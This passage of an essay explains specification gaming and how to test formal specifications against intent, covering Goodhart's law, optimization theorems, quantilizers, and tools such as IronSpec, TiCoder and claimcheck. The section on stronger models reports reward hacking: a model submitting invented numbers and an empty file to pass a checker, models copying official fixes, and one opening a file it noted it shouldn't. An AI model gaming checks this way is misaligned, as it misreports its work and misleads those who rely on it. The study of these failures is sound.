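Suppose the site starts with a and b at 1 and c and d at 7, which gives a utility of 16. As the system moves resources into revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. But a + b can still go higher, so the system continues until a and b are about 7.07 and c and d are 0. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

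Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the system settles on a final state, every number omitted from the score is at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured number, and get a higher score.

That may be tolerable if the minimum isn't too bad. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

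- For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the state either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted number can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete measure eventually brings utility down to or below any level u, however low. The proof starts with the feasible states whose utility is at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest score on the measure. From that state, the system can lower the omitted number further and raise a measured one. The new state scores higher than every state with utility at least u, so its own utility must be below u. A system that keeps improving its score must end up in states like this. Conversely, if the first condition fails, a system can fully optimize at least one incomplete measure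 while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The website's loss is bounded only because its resource limit uses squared terms. Pushing well-being below zero would free no more resources, so the system would gain nothing from it.

A pass-or-fail check doesn't reward higher scores, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. But the argument for the first theorem works for the solver that returns the cheapest timetable. If ignoring an unwritten requirement would make a timetable cheaper, that timetable isn't the cheapest, so the solver won't return it.

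The model assumes that everything the person values competes for the same resources, so it doesn't show that a solver will neglect a requirement that uses none of them. It also assumes that the measure is incomplete but otherwise accurate, which excludes random error and tampering. The second theorem describes where optimization ends, but not how soon it starts to do harm. On the website, the first part of the optimization brought only gains.

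Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the system keeps every omitted number fixed, any gain on a suitable measure is a real gain. But the system then has to identify what to keep fixed, and the designers couldn't list everything themselves. Alternatively, a person can update the measure at intervals so that it covers whatever currently adds the most utility per unit of resources. At the start, resources put into the website's revenue add seven times as much utility as resources put into well-being, so a + b is a good measure until the numbers reach 5. Updating the measure works only if the system doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

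### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. In its basic model, a regulator can't see how good a state is, so she permits every state whose measure reaches some threshold, just as an accept-or-reject check permits every answer that passes it.

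*Regressional* Goodhart comes from random error. If a measure is the true value plus an error, answers with high scores tend to have errors that raise their scores. When the true value and the error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average has an expected true value only 2 points above average. Picking the highest score still helps, but the expected gain in true value is smaller than the gain in score.

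*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a measure works in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones, like a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm. The website is an example, since a + b rises with utility only up to a point. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without improving what it measures, as when a teacher raises students' grades without improving their learning. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when another party with different goals exploits the measure. Examples are the rival college's solver and the people in a story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

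The damage from strong selection depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that over-optimizing a measure can be harmful, not just useless, if very large gaps between the measure and the goal are common enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the extremal form of Goodhart's law is hard to anticipate, because behavior can change sharply with little warning. Someone who tests a specification with a weak solver may see no bad answers until a stronger solver finds one.

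### Whether stronger AI models exploit checks more

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small model and evaluate it. It read the checking program, which only looked for three numbers in a report and for a model file, and submitted invented numbers with an empty file.

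DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited such gaps in 13.9% of its runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek-V3 had much less reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain the higher rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 0%.

A few bad examples in fine-tuning can make a model much more likely to learn an exploit during later reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a faulty check through reinforcement learning alone. The experimenters then fine-tuned models that hadn't learned the exploit on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed it. All of these models then learned it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached exploit rates of 80–90% during training. The order of training tasks can also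 affect when exploitation begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used simulations to find an order that let a model train 96.6% longer before it began to exploit the tasks.

Comparisons of successive models show no steady trend in deliberate exploitation. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 passing attempts for evidence of it. On the programming benchmark SWEBench Pro, they found such evidence on 24% of the tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 2% for GPT-5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

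Much of the exploitation consisted of copying the official fix from the project's version history. Luo and colleagues don't credit the later drop to better-behaved models, because they hadn't standardized what each model could access. OpenAI has separate evidence of improvement. In its simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. The 73% doesn't measure how often ordinary users would accept a bad fix, because a copied official fix usually works and would satisfy someone who only wants the bug gone. Copying does, however, defeat the purpose of a test of programming ability.

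Other tests give very different rates. *CheatBench*, from the Center for AI Safety, plants shortcuts such as ready-made answers and records whether models use them. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports rates from 48.2% for Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. It also reports that Fable 5.1's rate was 5% on some game tasks but 100% on knowledge work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a rate of 11% for the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

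In a test by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited 0.8% of its opportunities to cheat and Claude Fable 5.2 exploited 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even a low rate matters when a model meets many such opportunities. If they are independent, a model with a rate of 0.8% has a 55% chance of exploiting at least one of a hundred opportunities.

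The three-solver comparison suggests why greater ability can raise or lower the rate. A stronger model finds more shortcuts, but it also needs less effort to do the task properly, so a shortcut saves it less work. This fits *SpecBench* (2026), where stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap was never zero. It also fits *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), where most models exploited games more often as the games got harder. In Thaman's study, models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more on harder versions. In one *CheatBench* task, a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein found a file of another agent's designs, wrote that it shouldn't look, and then opened the file.

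These results are weak evidence about hostile solvers, since saving effort explains them well enough. A hostile solver might also avoid a shortcut that looked like a test. *CheatBench* (2026) warns that a low score shows only that a model didn't take the planted opportunities.

### Removing the solver's choice

A user can try to prevent these failures by leaving the solver no choice among accepted answers. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano proposed asking only for the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. The user asks whether a proof of length 1 exists, then length 2, and so on until the answer is yes. She then asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continues this way to find the proof one digit at a time. She puts each question to a fresh solver, and an automatic filter reports a "yes" only after that solver shows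 it a valid proof.

A solver can still say "no" falsely, and several solvers might do so together to steer the user towards a proof that serves their ends. Christiano had assumed that the threat of punishment would prevent this, and he gave up the scheme over this point. An interactive proof could in principle show that an answer is the first. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, give a short one for the registrar's question about renaming last year's exams. But they also show that for the hardest problems in NP, which include timetabling in general, a protocol with a fixed number of rounds probably doesn't exist, so the number of rounds would have to grow with the size of the problem.

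Even a perfect scheme of this kind doesn't make the chosen answer good. Christiano acknowledged that if nearly every accepted cure for cancer also killed everyone, the first one probably would too. Choosing the shortest answer can be worse than choosing at random, for the same reason that choosing the easiest one to produce can. If a sorting program only has to produce a list in increasing order, the shortest accepted program probably returns an empty list.

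*how to safely use an optimizer* proposes a random restriction instead. The user picks a random rule that gives every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only answers numbered 0. With m = 1,000, about ten of the registrar's 10,000 accepted timetables remain. The chance that at least one of the 200 bad ones remains is at most 200/1,000, so a hostile solver that could always return a bad timetable can now do so at most 20% of the time. If only two timetables were bad, the limit would be 0.2%.

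The method needs m to be much larger than the number of bad accepted answers but smaller than the number of all accepted answers, and the user usually knows neither number. If she lowers m whenever the solver returns nothing, a hostile solver can keep returning nothing until a bad answer qualifies. The restriction also makes a good answer harder to find.

In the comments, Gwern objected that most answers may be bad. A plan for curing cancer might leave the default password on a database because most plans do, and thieves could then steal the AI system. The post's author replied that removing the deliberate adversary is still very useful. Both points are right, because a random restriction can bring a hostile solver's failure rate down towards a random solver's, but the random solver's rate may already be too high.

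### Limiting the search

*Satisficing* means accepting an answer that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a formal version. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by how well they are expected to achieve the stated goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10%.

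When a quantilizer picks at random from the top 10% of actions, each action is at most ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. If people doing a task cause a disaster once in 1,000 attempts, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100. If it picks from the top 0.1% instead, the limit rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

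Hard problems need a very small q, because hardly any ordinary attempt at an open Erdős problem succeeds. Taylor also shows that quantilizers do badly when they have to make many choices in a row. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that making a system optimize less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. And the guarantee holds only if the solver picks at random, and a user who sees a single answer from an untrusted solver can't confirm that it did. The random restriction doesn't have this weakness, because the user can check an answer's number herself.

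### Tightening the specification

The most direct remedy is to reject more bad answers. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), one task is to write a program that works out the layout of a web page. The setting "display: block" is correct for most elements, so the check gives credit for an element only if all its values are right. A program that always returns "display: block" therefore fails. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned during training to fill its answers with complicated-looking code, which made the AI model that judged them unreliable. Adding a style check stopped this.

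Thaman cut the rate of exploitation by 87.7% with simple repairs, such as removing files that contained answers, and the models completed just as many tasks. But *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found that models could exploit 47 of the 89 tasks in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0 when asked to try, and that blocking one exploit often left others open. If a solver picks among accepted answers at random, each repair reduces the risk in proportion to the bad answers it removes. If the solver looks for the easiest answer, a repair may only move it to the next easiest bad one, and a hostile solver needs just one bad answer that the repairs missed.

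Luo and colleagues saw this in one of the tasks they repaired. They removed the official solution from the project's version history, and the recorded exploit stopped working. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and when models tried the task again, they read it in one attempt in seven. After that copy was removed too, models didn't reach the hidden material in any new attempt, and in one they solved the task honestly.

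## Methods for testing a specification against what was meant

Luo and colleagues repaired that task only after models had exploited it, but people who rely on a specification would rather find its gaps before models exploit them. A computer can't compare a specification directly with what a person meant, but it can compare it with other evidence of what the person wanted, such as a program that works well, a few answers the person would accept or reject, or the original request.

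In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean turning informal wishes into conditions that a computer can check. He considers validating those conditions the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether they are right. Comparing the conditions with a substitute for the user's judgment will miss any error the substitute shares.

### Detecting vacuous clauses

Suppose engineers prove that a server obeys the rule "every request eventually gets a reply". If no request can ever arrive in their model of the server, the rule holds whether or not the server can reply. To check for this, they can replace "gets a reply" with something impossible and repeat the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the part about replies made no difference. This check is called *vacuity detection*. Ilan Beer and three colleagues published an efficient method for it in 2001.

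A solver could have exposed the contradictory clause in Amazon's specification by showing that no numbers met both of its conditions. The most drastic test of this kind is to try to prove "false", which CertiK's auditors managed to do.

Vacuity detection finds clauses that can never fail, but not clauses that are merely too weak. The sorting specification that accepts an empty list isn't vacuous, since it rejects 3, 1, 2. IronSpec, the set of tools that Goldweber and colleagues built for the language Dafny, has another quick check for such cases, which looks at which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention. It gives its strongest warning if no postcondition depends on the input or if none constrains the output, and a milder one if they constrain only part of the output. "The output is in increasing order" doesn't mention the original list, so it gets the strongest warning.

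This check led Goldweber and colleagues to five of the ten errors they found in six verified systems. In Amazon's encryption library, the specification constrained only some parts of the output, so a function that "encrypted" every message as a single zero byte would have passed verification. The library's actual code appeared to be correct.

A bad specification can easily pass this check. If the sorting specification also required the output to be as long as the input, the strongest warning would disappear, but a program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0 would still meet the specification.

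### Changing the specification or the program

If a program already has a proof, the program is evidence of what its developers wanted. Suppose a division program takes a and b and returns a quotient q and a remainder r. Its specification requires a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r ≤ b. The second ≤ should be <, because the specification allows 12 ÷ 4 to be 2 with remainder 4.

IronSpec looks for such slips by *mutation*, making one small change to the specification at a time. It discards any changed version that is equivalent to the original or weaker, since the program would meet it anyway, and any that has become vacuous. Then it repeats the whole proof with each remaining version. If the program divides correctly, the proof still passes when < replaces ≤, so the program does more than the original specification demands. The tester then decides whether anyone wanted what the original allows and the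 stricter version forbids, which here is a remainder equal to b.

Goldweber and colleagues found 61 changed versions of specifications that the programs still met, including some from tests on small specifications with planted errors. They judged 13 of these to be false alarms because the developers had left the specification weak on purpose. The others helped them find errors in two of the six real systems. One was a verified file server whose specification would have accepted a server that always answered certain requests with an error, a weakness its developers already knew about. Finding it took one or two hours of human work, but testing one part of a larger system's specification took 21 computers almost three hours.

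Mutation misses a mistake that the program and the specification share. If the division program returned 2 with remainder 4, the proof would fail with the stricter specification, so IronSpec would discard the correction. Changing one symbol also can't add a whole missing condition.

A tester can change the program instead of the specification and see whether the proof still passes. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand when they turned off IronFleet's duplicate removal. Goldweber and colleagues prefer to change the specification because it is shorter, and because a prover can often determine which of two specifications is stricter. AlphaVerus, a system that uses a language model to write verified code, tries to write a trivial program that meets the specification. This is a good way to find the gaps that a solver trying to save effort would find, though a failed attempt doesn't show that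 a stronger solver would fail too.

### Running the specification on good and bad answers

A computer can often evaluate a postcondition on a particular input and output without a program that implements it. Lahiri describes two measures based on this. Given a set of correct input-output pairs (i, o), a specification S is *sound* on the set if S(i, o) is true for every pair. It is *complete* on the set if S(i, o′) is false whenever a wrong output o′ replaces o. A failure of soundness is a false rejection, and a failure of completeness is a false acceptance.

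One of his examples is a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the items two lists have in common. It requires every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] it accepts [2] and an empty list as well as the correct answer, [2, 3]. Automated testing exposed the gap, and the fix was to require an item to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

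*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to specifications for 1,006 programming problems. Its tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on wrong outputs, typically about 2,600 per problem. These come from running deliberately broken versions of a correct program and from directly changing the correct program's output.

The process found 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6% of the total, although human experts had already reviewed the specifications. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is absent. The specification also accepted −9 and −8. A reviewer could easily miss this because no sensible program would return such an answer.

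Post2Exe could convert only 85% of the postconditions, and people had to review the rest, such as those that refer to infinitely many numbers. Vempaty and colleagues point out that it also can't detect a missing requirement if no test case violates it. Xie and colleagues tested only postconditions because they considered preconditions simple enough to review by eye. But their test inputs come from a generator that must obey the precondition, so if a precondition wrongly excludes some inputs, the tests exclude them too.

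### Proving and disproving consequences

A tester can prove small facts that should follow from a specification instead of running examples. Goldweber and colleagues show how this works with the faulty sorting specification. The tester takes the input 42, 1, 500 and the output 42, 500, which is missing the 1, and asks Dafny to prove that the specification rejects the pair. Dafny fails. The failure might only mean that Dafny needs help with the proof, so the tester then asks it to prove that the specification accepts the pair. Dafny proves this immediately, which confirms that the specification is wrong.

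Such proofs are usually short because they concern particular values. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of them for five small specifications. Of these, 49 needed no extra lines, and the other 21 needed fewer than two on average. Together, the 70 proofs exposed every planted error.

Goldweber and colleagues also found three errors in a verified version of QBFT, a protocol that keeps a blockchain's servers in agreement even if some of them are malicious. Part of its specification describes what a malicious server can do. The researchers expected such a server to be able to copy a signed approval from any message it received into a new one, but the specification allowed this for only some types of message. When they removed the restriction, the proof that the servers stay in agreement failed.

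The proof had passed before only because two errors in the specification cancelled out. One let malicious servers forge the approvals of honest ones, and the other, a restriction on copying, kept the forgeries from doing any damage. Someone who read only the main theorem, that the servers always agree, would have missed both errors.

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures use the same method for mathematics. Their collection includes 2,144 small test statements, more than a quarter of the total, and nearly all have proofs. The faulty definition behind Erdős problem 707 would have passed a test that {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set modulo 7. Because it allowed v = 0, it would have failed a test that every perfect difference set is finite, but somebody would have had to think of writing that test.

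*Formal Conjectures* reports running automatic provers such as DeepMind's AlphaProof on its whole collection, trying both to prove and to disprove each statement. If a prover disproves a known theorem, the formal statement must be wrong. If it quickly proves the formal version of a famous open problem, that version may be easier than the problem itself. The paper reports that most of the results people inspect are misformalizations.

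A failed attempt to disprove a formal statement is weak evidence that the statement matches what was meant. In repeated runs on a fixed set of 100 statements, AlphaProof did not disprove any, though a later audit found four that cannot be proved as written. An unexpected proof is also becoming a weaker sign of a faulty statement as provers improve. Of 100 open problems in another fixed set, 13 now have formal proofs. The maintainers therefore have a person compare the statement with the original problem whenever someone proves an open conjecture.

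### Asking the user about one example

Someone who can't write a specification may still recognize a wrong answer. TiCoder, a programming assistant that Lahiri describes, uses this ability to resolve ambiguous requests. It has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their results differ, and shows the user one of those results. The user replies "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards the programs that don't fit the reply.

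For example, a user requests a program that finds the elements two lists share. TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, which rules out every program that keeps repeats. For the earlier request to remove duplicates from a list, the input [3, 1, 3] would separate the two readings. If each question halves the remaining candidates, ten questions are enough to narrow 1,024 candidates to one.

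In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also found the work less demanding with the tool. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the improvement is large.

TiCoder's questions can't expose a misreading that all its candidate programs share, because those programs all give the same output. This may happen often if one model writes all the candidates. The user also has to know the right answer to each question, which is easy when the question is about a short list but much harder when it is about the tax on an unusual inheritance.

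### Translating the specification back into English

A model can also compare the specification with the original request. If one model sees both, it may overlook a missing condition, because after reading "sort this list" it expects the specification to describe sorting. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that avoids this by using two models. The first translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request. The second compares the translation with the request and decides whether they require the same thing.

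In one example, the request is to remove the first element of a list. The specification requires the result to equal the original from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model describes this in English as keeping every element except the last. The second model compares that description with the English request, and the mistake is obvious because the request removes the first element and the specification removes the last.

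Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, of which 1,854 matched and 1,380 did not. They made most of the mismatches by changing one side of a correct pair so that the two no longer matched. A judge could score well just by noticing which statements had been edited, so the researchers also edited 1,029 of the matching statements without changing their meaning, for instance by adding "and true".

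Each score below is the average of two percentages: the share of matching pairs the judge accepted and the share of mismatched pairs it rejected. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Language | Pairs | One model sees both texts | One model, also given a list of harmless edits and common errors | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 1,296 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 920 | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
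| Rocq | 656 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 362 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

The tool scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than a single model without the list. Part of this gain came from the list, which its judge also receives. Compared with a single model that had the list, the gain was 4.2 to 6.0 points. Keeping the request from the translator seems to matter. When Amster and colleagues showed the translator the request, the share of mismatches that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

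Most of claimcheck's gain over the single model with the list came from fewer false alarms, not from catching more errors. For Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of the mismatched statements, while the single model with the list rejected 95.9%. At the same rates, a reviewer with 1,000 Lean statements, 100 of them wrong, would get about 113 false alarms and miss 12 of the wrong statements with claimcheck. With the single model and the list, she would get about 265 false alarms but miss only four. If a false acceptance would have serious consequences, the simpler method is better for Lean, provided she has time to read the extra alarms.

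The advantage also nearly disappears with a strong judge. The main results use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of the four judges tested, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 alone without the list. The two-step method added 0.6 to 3.9 points and stayed within one point of Gemini's score alone with the list. Amster and colleagues made this comparison with a version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the formal statement. With Claude as the judge, that version had scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower than the standard one, so the standard version might help Gemini a little more. Even so, for Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, Gemini alone without the list beat the standard version with Claude, so choosing a better judge helped more than adding a translator.

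It isn't clear how well these scores carry over to mistakes that people and models make naturally. In the Isabelle and Rocq tests, most of the mismatched statements were the opposite of the requirement, which is easy to notice. In an earlier study of Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled, the two-step method scored 0.65 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 0.85 for a direct comparison. The statements in the new test were also all short, and a model that reads one theorem at a time might well miss an error like QBFT's, which was spread over several parts of a long specification.

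### Whether people can read specifications

All these methods end with a person deciding whether some behavior is what she wanted, and many developers of verified software rely only on people reading the specification. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they gave 62 participants short sets of formal rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag. The participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, and so whether the specification was adequate. If they answered no, they also had to say whether some permitted plan would lose or no plan could follow the rules.

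Participants were right 45% of the time on average, even though they earned money for each correct answer. Half of the rule sets were adequate, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to trust what they saw, and when the rules allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Most real harm from a bad specification comes from this kind of mistake.

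Each rule set appeared as a logical formula, indented English text or a decision tree, and the format made no detectable difference. According to the laboratory's own account, *The Illusion of Understanding* (Foy, 2023), the 13 participants who knew formal methods well did only slightly better than the others but were far more confident, whether right or wrong. Siu told Foy that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those for any real system.

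Apart from the notation, the task was hard because participants had to imagine every plan that the rules allowed, which a computer does much better, and most of them had only just learned the symbols. Someone who knows the subject and has time to study a specification should do better. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues discuss, students on a course about formal specification correctly interpreted 89% of symbols and 79% of logical implications, but only 63% of incomplete operations, the kind of question that matters most for finding gaps.

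The experiment suggests that translating a specification into English, as claimcheck does, won't be enough if a person then has to work out its consequences alone. The indented text was a fairly literal translation. A model's summary might be easier to follow, but it still seems wiser to have a computer search for a losing plan and show it to the person. Developers in the TiCoder study did much better at the easier task of judging one concrete result at a time, though nobody has compared the two approaches on the same problems.

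### Finding a missing rule

AI models also do much better when they are told what to look for. In Anthropic's study of logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5's code review found nearly twice as many of the known bugs when the researchers named the broken rule. More mechanical methods depended even more on knowing the rule. Help Net Security reports that model-assisted fuzzing and symbolic execution, which works out what a program would do for whole classes of inputs at once, found nothing without it. Logic bugs often produce wrong answers without causing a crash, so a tool that searches only for crashes will miss many of them.

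Newer models can guess many of the rules, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only one of the 21 known bugs without being given the rules. The researchers also found new bugs. One, in macOS, could let an ordinary user take control of the whole computer, and Apple didn't need to give the model a rule against this.

This suggests that models could also propose requirements that a specification's author left out. Before proving anything about Balancer, for instance, a team could have asked a model what every exchange ought to guarantee. The model might have named the missing rule about swapping one currency for another and back. A model could also remind the registrar about students who use wheelchairs, since many colleges have to plan for them.

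It can only suggest rules it can infer from the code, the request or what people usually want. Suppose a brass band has just started practising next to one of the registrar's exam rooms on Tuesday afternoons, and nobody in her office knows. She has never rejected a timetable because of the band, so none of her examples of bad timetables involves it. Her request doesn't mention noise, and neither would an English translation of her two conditions. If TiCoder showed her a timetable with an exam in that room on a Tuesday afternoon, she would approve it.

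## How much of a high-stakes decision can be written down

Once the registrar hears about the brass band, she can add a condition and ask for a new timetable, since nobody wants a noisy exam room. Many decisions are harder to repair. Suppose a city council has to decide whether to close the smaller of the city's two hospitals, which is on the east side and is old and expensive to run. An AI system recommends closing it and gives a valid proof that this is the best choice. Before the system could prove this, somebody had to write down what "best" means.

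### The parts of a decision

A formal version of the decision needs a list of options, constraints that rule some of them out, and a prediction of what each option would lead to. It also needs a value for every possible result and a rule about whose interests count. One common way to combine these is to choose, among the options that meet the constraints, the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ p(s | a) uᵢ(s).

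Here s is a possible result, p(s | a) is the probability that option a leads to it, uᵢ(s) is how good s is for person i, and wᵢ is how much that person's interests count. uᵢ includes the trade-offs, so it must measure a longer ambulance ride and a lower tax bill on the same scale. If the council could fill in every term, checking the recommendation would take only arithmetic.

| Part | Can be stated exactly | Can only be estimated | Disputed |
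|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Close the hospital, keep it, or turn it into a day clinic | What a clinic would cost | Whether to consider raising taxes instead |
| Constraints | The budget limit, the legal minimum of nurses per bed | Whether the city could still meet them in ten years | What counts as "reasonable access" to emergency care |
| Consequences | Today's bed numbers and road distances | Future ambulance times, extra deaths, how many nurses would leave | Which forecasts to trust |
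| Values and trade-offs | Any official figure for what the city will spend to prevent a death | What residents would pay for a shorter journey | How much money justifies a longer journey |
| Whose interests count | Who lives inside the city limits | How many outsiders use the hospital | Whether outsiders and future residents count, and how much |

Even the exact entries involve choices. The city limits are a matter of record, but if the council counts only the people inside them, it ignores a farmer just outside whose nearest emergency department may close. The list of options is exact only because somebody stopped adding to it, so a proof that closing the hospital beats the other two options doesn't cover a fourth, such as keeping just the emergency department.

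### Problems that change as people work on them

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, discussed problems like this in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). A well-structured problem has a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can also describe every situation that might come up while solving it, and if the problem involves the physical world, the description has to be accurate. Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client and the architect don't start with a full list of requirements, and they think of more requirements with each choice they make.

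Simon thought a program could handle such problems as an architect does, by splitting the house into smaller problems, such as the heating, that are well structured on their own. He warned that people who work this way tend to neglect the connections between the parts. One team in the city might show that ambulances can reach the main hospital in time, assuming that crews can leave as soon as they arrive. Another might show that the main hospital can treat all the patients if it runs nearly full. But crews often have to wait outside a full hospital, so the two results may be incompatible.

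Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were much more pessimistic. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called public policy problems "wicked" and argued that people can't state such a problem without already having a solution in mind. If the east side hospital loses money because it has too few patients, the council may want to close it. If it loses money because the government pays too little for treating poor patients, the obvious remedy is to change the payments. Rittel and Webber also argued that planners never have a complete list of solutions, that they have no final test of a solution because its effects continue for years, and that they can't experiment freely because every attempt changes people's lives.

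Some of this also applies to problems that engineers handle well. A city can't build a bridge as an experiment either, but engineers calculate the loads and most bridges stay up. People can also check whether a plan meets one condition without a complete list of options. The argument is more damaging to a proof that a plan is *best*, because the plan is best only for one way of describing the problem, and council members may reasonably describe it differently.

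The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a similar difficulty in single words. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but whether it covers a child's electric toy car is unclear. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules. He didn't think more careful drafting could remove it completely, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't decided what they want in the others. The rule's aim becomes definite only when the toy car arrives and somebody weighs the children's pleasure against the peace of the park.

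The council would face this problem if the law required "reasonable access to emergency care" and someone proposed a clinic where nurses consult a doctor by video. The people who wrote the law may never have thought about video, so there may be no original intent for the council to find.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract can't cover every eventuality, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what it leaves out. In a 1997 paper on private prisons, Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed that a contractor can have too strong an incentive to cut costs, because it ignores the damage to any aspect of quality that the contract can't specify. If the city paid a private company to treat the east side's patients, it could put a maximum waiting time in the contract but would struggle to specify how carefully a doctor should listen.

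Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied in 1999 that gaps need not matter if the parties can foresee what each possible outcome would be worth to them, even if they can't describe it in advance. They can agree on a procedure now and fill in the descriptions later. Such foresight is a strong assumption for a company and even more so for a council, whose members may not know what the hospital is worth to them.

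### Unknown, unexpressed and disputed goals

These arguments involve three different obstacles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Sometimes people don't know what they want. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked for a choice between a certain result and a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it, but when the same result was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did. A council member whose answers change with the wording like this has no settled trade-off to write down. She may need time, or a visit to the east side, before she has one.

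In other cases, people know what they want but can't express it. An experienced nurse may recognize an unsafe ward at once but be unable to write rules that separate safe wards from unsafe ones. Methods that show people concrete examples, such as TiCoder, are well suited to such cases.

People can also know exactly what they want, say it clearly and still disagree. Suppose the city has three groups of equal size. East side residents would most like to keep the hospital, then convert it to a clinic, then close it. West side taxpayers would most like to close it, then keep it, then convert it. The doctors' supporters would most like to convert it, then close it, then keep it. Two of the three groups then prefer keeping to converting, two prefer converting to closing, and two prefer closing to keeping. Whatever the council chooses, a majority would rather have something else.

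Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. The formula for V(a) avoids Arrow's result by using how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. But somebody then has to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. The residents may disagree about that too, and better notation and examples won't settle the disagreement.

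### Choosing a refrigerator

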